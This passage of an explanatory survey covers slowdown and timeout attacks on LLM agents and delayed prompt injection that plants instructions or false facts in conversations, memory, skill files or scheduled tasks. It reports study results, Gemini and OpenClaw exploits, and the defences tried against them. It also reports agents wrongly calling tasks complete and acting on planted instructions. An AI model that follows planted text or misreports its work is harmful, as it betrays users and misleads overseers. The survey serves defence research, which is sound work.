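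A monitor can notice the extra work only by comparing the time, calls or tokens a task uses with what similar tasks normally need. Hard tasks also take longer than usual, and Li, Mu and colleagues point out that a patient attacker can stay within this normal variation. A monitor strict enough to catch the attacker would also interrupt some legitimate work.

### When a late action fails

A delay does harm only if something expires in the meantime. Suppose a railway holds a seat for five minutes. An agent that needs 30 seconds can buy the ticket, but one that needs 325 seconds loses the seat. The accuracy figures for the shopping agents measure whether the agent chose the right product, not whether it did so in time. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* makes a similar point about robots, that researchers have to demonstrate the harm on a particular system, with its own deadline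 and fallback, rather than assume it.

A missed time limit can also start a loop. If a call needs 40 seconds and the agent's software gives up after 30, each retry fails in the same way, and ten attempts take five minutes without producing a result. Jiang and colleagues warned in their browser study that an agent can also get stuck requesting a new login code whenever the old one expires.

False timeouts alone can make an agent fail many more of its tasks. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) inserted timeout errors into the tool calls of an agent running Qwen3.8-Flash on tasks such as airline and retail customer service. With four errors per task, its success rate fell from 76% to 43%, while its token use rose by only 22%. Measuring token use alone would have missed most of the harm.

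### Limits on time, calls and spending

A time limit on each call doesn't limit the whole task. Fifteen calls of 30 seconds each stay within a 30-second limit but take seven and a half minutes in sequence. A deadline for the whole task prevents this, as long as each call gets only the time that remains and a retry doesn't restart the clock. Limits on tokens or calls control costs but not time, because a single call that takes an hour could stay within both.

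Chen and colleagues combine these limits in trusted software outside the agent's control. The software divides a task into steps and sets each step's token budget only once, so the agent can't get more tokens by retrying or changing its plan. Further attempts at a failed step draw on a small reserve shared by the whole task. The software also sets a time limit for each call and a deadline for the task. The table compares this system with a similar agent without these controls, at the highest level of each attack.

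| Attack | Tokens without the controls | Tokens with them | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding in up to four tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The controls saved the most tokens against very large results. Against repeated padding, they saved less than a quarter of the tokens and made more tasks fail. Without an attack, they barely affected token use or task failures overall.

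Across all levels of the timeout attack, the system completed 55% of tasks with the reserve for further attempts and 31% without it. An agent needs some retries, so it is better to limit them than to forbid them. However, the timeouts were only error messages, and the study measured tokens and completed tasks, not lateness.

Zhang and colleagues tested limits on the size of the prompt, its growth between calls, the number of calls and total spending. These limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks when they were replayed. The check on growth stopped most of them and raised two false alarms in 1,050 ordinary runs. It would not detect a tool that returned a short answer very late.

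At its middle setting of five turns, the limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. Applying it only when the prompt was also growing unusually fast removed these interruptions and still stopped all 41 attacks. The spending limit continued to stop seven of the 60 workflows.

Another way to save tokens is to store less of each tool result. When old results were deleted, agents using each of two providers completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on those results. When the results were replaced with short summaries of the facts, agents completed 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other.

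### Tight and loose limits

If a limit is tight, an attacker can make a task fail by pushing it just past the limit. Li and Wang's rewording would do this to any agent that fails when it runs out of tool calls. A loose limit leaves room to add delay. If an agent usually finishes in 30 seconds and its deadline is two minutes, an attacker can add almost 90 seconds without causing a failure. Zhou and colleagues found that limits on tokens and calls reduced the costs their attack caused but did not stop it, because the agent still used most of its allowance.

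Knowing how long successful tasks take helps in choosing a time limit, but a slowdown still reduces how many decisions an agent can make within it. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) compared limits of 60 to 150 seconds for robots controlled by a language model. Limits of 60 and 80 seconds cut off more of the difficult tasks, while 120 and 150 seconds mostly allowed more retries, which rarely succeeded. The researchers chose 100 seconds. In that time, the robot can make about 21 decisions at the usual 4.7 seconds per model call, but only 14 at 7.1 seconds, the slowest average they measured with attacks or defences.

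A system could instead raise a task's limit when it can confirm that the task is progressing. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a spending limit that rose from $0.10 to as much as $0.16 as the agent passed verified milestones. The agent completed 22 of 24 tasks, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of $0.10. All nine tasks that the fixed limit interrupted had passed nine of their ten milestones. But the rising limit also allowed more spending, so the test doesn't show that checking progress caused the improvement.

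*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) suggests that a robot that runs out of time could give a partial answer or switch to a smaller, faster model, though this would sometimes cut off a useful explanation. When an agent is making a payment, switching models would be risky, because an attacker could slow the agent down so that the weaker model decides. Stopping and asking the user would be safer.

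### Requests that finish after a timeout

A timeout shows only that no answer came in time. The service may never have received the request, may have completed it but had its reply lost, or may still be working on it. If the ticket agent sends its order again in either of the last two cases, the user may pay for two tickets.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs across six simulated services, with instructions to carry out each action exactly once. When the reply to a request was lost, the six strongest models caused a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again. When the request was still in progress and finished 90 seconds after the agent sent it, they caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. Their check found nothing, so they sent the request again, and both requests went through.

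An agent can't fully solve this by being more careful. Li proves it by comparing two cases. In the first, the service never received the request, so the agent can complete the task only by resending it. Suppose it does so within *T* seconds. In the second, the original request is still in progress and will take more than *T* seconds to finish. Until it finishes, the agent sees the same timeout and the same empty results from its checks in both cases. It will therefore resend the request in the second case too, causing a duplicate. The agent can avoid this only if it knows how long a request can remain in progress.

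An agent can wait and then check, but it has to guess how long to wait. Alternatively, the service can accept an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to one intended action and reuses whenever it retries. The service carries out the action at most once for each key and responds to repeats with the original result. Li's simulated billing service follows the rules that the payment company Stripe documents for its own keys. It also rejects a key if someone reuses it with different payment details.

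The table shows how often four models completed the task without a duplicate when the first request finished late.

| Method | Finished after 90 s | Finished after 40 s to 2 h | Average task time in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special handling | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Check 1 minute after the request | 43% | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Check 5 minutes after the request | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
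| Check 1 hour after the request | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys available for every action | 91% | 92% | 0.9 min |

Waiting works well if the delay is short and has a known limit. Otherwise, keys are faster and more reliable. No late request caused a duplicate when the agent reused the original key. The remaining duplicates occurred because the agent had sent its first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry. The agent's software could prevent both by creating the key itself and keeping it.

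*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calculates the key from the agent, the action, its details and the time period in which it falls. Including the period lets a user deliberately buy the same ticket again later. But if the software recalculates the key for a retry in the next period, the service will treat the retry as a new action. An attacker could cause this by delaying the retry, so the software should store the first key and reuse it.

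Retries without the model's knowledge are especially risky. Some client software automatically repeats any request that times out. In Li's tests, adding such software reduced the share of runs with no missing or duplicate actions from 72% to 50%. Users may not find out about a duplicate action, because the agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained one.

A promise to check before repeating a request can also increase duplicates. When Li tested software that made this promise to the model, GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate on requests that finished late rose from 50% to 71%, because the model relied on the check and asked a human operator for help less often. Chen and colleagues' system likewise checks the state of the service before it retries an action whose outcome is unknown. Such a check is safe only if it can also establish that no earlier request is still in progress.

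The faults Li describes were accidental, but an attacker who can delay a request until the agent gives up could cause the same duplicates without changing the request's contents.

Deadlines can help if the service enforces them. The agent could send a deadline with its request, and the service would refuse to complete the action after that time. The agent would then know how long to wait before checking whether the action was completed. If the deadline exists only in the agent's software, the agent stops waiting when it passes, but the service may still complete the action.

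### Expiry times on information and approvals

Information the agent has read can also have an expiry time. The ticket agent's software might reject a fare more than 20 seconds old and make the agent look it up again. This limits how far a slowdown attack can lengthen the gap between reading the fare and buying the ticket, but the fare can still change within those 20 seconds. A purchase request with a maximum price protects the user better, if the railway accepts one.

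Approvals can expire in the same way, which gives an attacker less time to change what the user approved. The service should check for both expiry and withdrawal as it carries out the action.

Like any other tight limit, an expiry time lets an attacker block a task by slowing the agent down. If a fare reading expires after 20 seconds and an attacker makes each step take a minute, the agent will keep rereading the fare and never buy the ticket. If approvals keep expiring, the user has to keep renewing them and may stop reading what they approve. The software therefore needs a limit on renewals too, after which it stops and reports the delay.

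## Injected instructions that take effect later

A slowdown attack typically adds seconds or minutes to a task, but with a delayed trigger, an agent can act on an attacker's text days or weeks after reading it. Suppose the ticket agent reads an online travel guide while planning a holiday, and hidden text in the guide leads it to save a stranger's email address as the user's own. Two weeks later, the user asks for a train ticket. The agent looks up the address in its notes and sends the ticket to the stranger.

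Injected instructions can remain in the conversation, which the model rereads at every turn, until they take effect. They can also remain in long-term memory, a set of notes that carries over between conversations, or in a skill file, where an agent keeps its own instructions for a type of task.

The delay makes the harm hard to notice and trace, because nothing in the later request links the harm to the travel guide. The agent may also do everything the user asked. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li and colleagues found that agents with planted instructions still completed 78% of users' tasks, so a user would often see only a finished task.

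### The Sleeper Attack study

Li and colleagues, who first published their study in May 2026, call this pattern a Sleeper Attack. They divide it into a planting stage, in which the agent reads and keeps the hostile text, and a trigger stage, in which a later request leads the agent to act on it.

The planted text was a complete instruction, an instruction with missing details that the agent had to get from the user, or a false fact. The researchers wrote 474 cases and ran each in four settings, for 1,896 tests per model. Three settings differed in where the text was stored, and the fourth was a direct attack within a single request. A language model simulated the tools, so no real payments or deletions took place. The table shows average success rates across seven models released between late 2024 and early 2026.

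| Planted text | Direct attack | Conversation | Memory | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction with missing details | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Resistance to direct attacks was a poor predictor of resistance to delayed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 6% of direct instructions but 93% of instructions in a skill file. GPT-5.4 ignored every complete instruction left in the conversation but followed 35% of those in memory. The delay alone may not explain these gaps, because the direct and delayed attacks also used different wording.

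False facts worked best, probably because the agent doesn't have to adopt a new goal. In one case, the user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product whose number was on file. The agent used the right tool but deleted the wrong product, because the attacker had supplied the number on file.

Li and colleagues repeated the attack in OpenCode, an existing agent framework, with working files, databases and web requests. It succeeded in 40% of 150 tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39% with DeepSeek-V3.2, so the effect doesn't depend on simulated tools.

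### What sets the instruction off

Instructions left in the conversation were usually set to take effect when the agent used a particular tool. Li and colleagues also tried conditions based on the content of the user's request. They tested 50 cases of each type on two Qwen models.

| Trigger | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a particular tool | 12% | 12% |
| Reference to time | 88% | 82% |
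| Expression of emotion | 86% | 76% |
| Place or keyword | 72% | 64% |
| Combination of cues | 78% | 72% |

Even with 50 cases, the difference between the first row and the others is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 6 to 24% for the tool trigger and 76 to 94% for the time cue on Qwen3.5-Plus. The study doesn't explain the difference. It may be easier for a model to check a condition when it first reads a request than to detect, partway through a plan, that it is about to use a certain tool.

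The time cue was a mention of time in the user's request, not a clock reaching a certain hour. The results give the success rate only when the cue was present. They don't show how reliably the instruction stayed inactive without the cue, as it must for an attacker to stay hidden.

### Second chances and long waits

An injected instruction that fails once can still work later. Of the instructions that Qwen3.5-Plus had saved to memory, 41% took effect in the original session. Li and colleagues then gave the failed cases one more trigger request in a new session, which raised the total to 86%. For false facts in memory, the total rose from 61% to 94%. For instructions in skill files, it rose only from 27% to 29%.

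Starting a new conversation therefore removes text that was only in the old one, but gives text in memory another chance to take effect. Long waits within a session helped only a little. With false facts and Qwen3.5-Plus, the attack's success rate over 20 requests fell from 63% to 41% for text in the conversation, but only from 69% to 63% for text in a skill file.

### Where in a task the agent reads the instruction

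An injection's position within a task also affects whether it works, although the research on this concerns instructions meant to take effect at once. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) placed an instruction in one of the first five tool results that an agent would receive. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, with 20 trials per position.

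| Tool result with the instruction | Trials that reached it | Trials that followed it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The success rate is the share of trials in which the agent reached the instruction, multiplied by the share of those in which the agent then followed it. Most of the decline occurred because agents often finished before they reached the later results. All 20 scenarios needed at most three tools, so an agent could reach the fourth or fifth result only by making extra calls. Among agents that did reach the instruction, the share that followed it fell from 67% to 57% to 29% over the first three positions. With only seven such trials at each of the second and third positions, that fall could be due to chance.

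Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow an injected instruction at any position. At the first position, it made no tool calls in 9 of the 20 trials, so part of its perfect score came from not using the tools.

Rashidi suggests checking only the first tool result, which would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks. That share depends on how the experiment distributed the instructions, with equal numbers at each position. An attacker who knew about the check would put the instruction in the second result instead.

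Longer tasks give some support to the idea that early injections work better. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks, averaging about 16 steps each, in 28 simulated environments. Attacks succeeded more often when the agent met the instruction earlier in the task, or when the instruction was in the last field of a tool's result rather than an earlier one. The attacks placed instructions only where agents had read in trial runs without an attack, so failure to reach the instruction should matter less here than in Rashidi's study. But an early instruction also leaves the agent more steps to carry it out, and the comparison covered only one of the benchmark's six injection styles. Against GPT-5, success ranged from 1% to 59% depending on the style.

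If a delayed instruction is stored in memory, the agent may automatically read it early in a request. Li and colleagues told agents with a memory to review it at the start of each request, before calling any other tool.

### Gemini and the next turn of the conversation

When Google's assistant Gemini read untrusted text, such as an email, it would not use tools that reach the user's private data during the same turn. Security researcher Johann Rehberger found in 2023 that this restriction ended with the turn. An email could therefore plant an instruction that made Gemini open a private document when the user sent their next message, as he described in *Google Gemini*, a 2024 post on the blog Embrace The Red. Google confirmed that it was tracking the problem.

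In February 2025 (date from the OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory*, 2025), Rehberger disclosed that attackers could use the same delay to plant false memories. When a user asked Gemini to summarise a document, hidden text in the document led Gemini to add a condition to the summary. When the user then gave an ordinary reply, Gemini treated it as a request to save false details about the user.

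Google assessed the risk as "low likelihood and low impact", according to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could find the entry and delete it. Techzine reported that Google had earlier blocked one way such attacks sent data out, but had not solved delayed tool use itself.

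Google responded more strongly to a second report that month. Nassi, Cohen and Yair, in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini's apps and Google Assistant through emails, shared documents and calendar invitations. In several of them, an ordinary reply from the user triggered the injected instruction, and the assistant then deleted calendar events, opened a window in the user's home or switched on the boiler. Google called the techniques theoretical, but began to require explicit approval for many sensitive operations and improved its filters for links and injected instructions. Nassi and his co-authors had rated 73% of the threats as high or critical. They judged that Google's changes could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

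### Scheduled tasks

If an agent runs all the time, an injected instruction can take effect without a message from the user. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes how the security company Zenity demonstrated this with OpenClaw in February 2026. Hidden text in a document led the agent to connect to a chat account that the researchers controlled. They used the account to alter the file that defines how OpenClaw behaves and to schedule a task that kept rewriting that file. If a user repaired the file but overlooked the task, the task would soon restore the altered version. The researchers withheld the text of the attack, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem is so bad*.

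HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* describes another demonstration, in which a web page led the agent to add instructions to a file it rereads periodically. The agent then waited for orders from the attacker's server. A real clock started each step, unlike in the tests with time cues.

### Reviewing what the agent stores

An injected instruction has to stay in storage until it is triggered, so a defender can try to stop it from being saved. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents saved planted instructions to memory in 84% of runs, far more often than they obeyed them in the same session. Checking what agents write to memory could therefore stop many instructions before they do any harm.

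The study compared three defences on 450 delayed attacks per model. The first added general advice on reliability to the agent's standing instructions. The second used a safety model to mark suspicious tool results. The third used a different safety model to check tool results and proposed writes to memory or skill files, and to block writes it classified as unsafe.

| Defence | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Average |
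|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 14.7% | 42.4% | 33.3% | 31.8% |
| Advice | 34.2% | 13.3% | 18.0% | 20.2% | 21.4% |
| Marked tool results | 30.7% | 9.8% | 22.0% | 16.9% | 19.8% |
| Checked results and writes | 22.2% | 11.3% | 16.9% | 15.1% | 16.4% |

The check on writes roughly halved the attacks' average success rate. The attacks were not adapted to the defences, so an attacker who knew about the check might do better. The comparison also doesn't show how many legitimate notes the check blocked.

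Reviewing what an agent writes to memory misses injected text that stays only in the conversation. False facts will also be hard to catch this way. A user who reviews saved memories might notice a wrong age or nickname, but probably not one wrong digit in a product number, and a safety model has no way to determine which number is correct.

Models used to judge safety make many mistakes even when they can see a whole run. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models judge 1,000 completed runs, some of which contained risks that took effect several turns after they were planted. GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe runs, but almost a third of the runs it flagged were safe. It identified the source of the risk in only 34% of the unsafe runs. LlamaGuard 4, the model that marked tool results in the Sleeper Attack study, caught 31% of the unsafe runs. These scores cover immediate as well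 as delayed risks.

### Recording where an instruction came from

An agent's software could instead label each piece of stored text with its source, such as the user or a web page, and keep the label when the agent uses the text. The software could then block any payment prompted by text from a web page, however long ago the agent read it. The labels would also let an investigator trace a harmful action back to the travel guide.

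*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* follows an attack through OpenClaw's scheduler from start to finish, then proposes a defence of this kind for always-on agents. The defence intercepts actions as the agent runs and identifies each one by a digest, a short code calculated from the action's exact details. The paper includes a proof of soundness for one of the defence's three tiers.

Labels are easy to lose when a model rewrites text. If an agent combines a user's preferences and a web page in one summary, the software has to treat the whole summary as untrusted or risk trusting the attacker's part. In Rehberger's memory attack, the condition appeared in Gemini's summary, so a label that recorded only the immediate writer would have named Gemini. A correct label also doesn't show whether a fact is true. The ticket agent needs train times from the railway's website, so a rule that barred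 all outside information from influencing its actions would make it useless.

### Asking again at the time of action

Requiring the user's explicit approval just before a sensitive action can stop an injected instruction, whatever its source or age. The software itself has to request the approval and record the answer. If the model instead infers approval from the conversation, an ordinary reply can count as approval, as happened with Gemini.

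Asking the user to confirm an action works best when the action has nothing to do with their request. Someone who has just thanked an assistant for a calendar summary would probably refuse to let it open a window. Confirmation works less well against a false fact, because the user did ask for the action. If a dialog asks whether to delete the discontinued product, the user will approve, even if the product number in the command belongs to another product. For the user to notice the error, the dialog would have to show the name listed under that number in the shop's own records.

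Users may also be too willing to give an agent the details an attack needs. In one simulated run, a user asked about coffee shops, and the agent asked for the identifier of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator. It then gave that person access to the repository and returned a list of coffee shops. Across delayed attacks with missing details, agents obtained everything they needed in 51% of runs. The simulated user was generally cooperative, so real users might refuse more often.

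Asking for consent misses any harmful action that the software doesn't class as sensitive, which may include saving a memory. A scheduled task may also run when nobody is there to answer, in which case it has to wait or rely on an earlier approval, which should have an expiry time.

### Tests that span several sessions

A test that stops after one request can't detect an attack designed to start on the second, and even several requests may not be enough. *HarnessRisk* (2026) gives the agent three user messages in sequence, so it can include content that becomes relevant only after an earlier step. But each run starts in a fresh environment, without anything the agent stored in earlier runs. To find instructions that survive a session, testers have to keep the memory, files and scheduled tasks but discard the conversation, as *Injection-Execution Dissociation* does.

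Testers also have to try more than one trigger request. A single attempt would have missed more than half of the saved instructions that Qwen3.5-Plus eventually followed from memory. Even repeated attempts cover only the triggers that testers think of, so an agent that passes may still hold a planted instruction that a different request would trigger. Inspecting what the agent has stored at the end of each test would catch some of these instructions.

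Long delays before an injected instruction takes effect are harder to reproduce. Li and colleagues' longest runs had 20 requests, which a busy user might make in a day. The security company Forcepoint describes a threat in which an agent trusts a false fact weeks after an attacker plants it, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. In those weeks, an agent may summarise its notes repeatedly, which could delete the planted text or merge it with notes that the user wrote.
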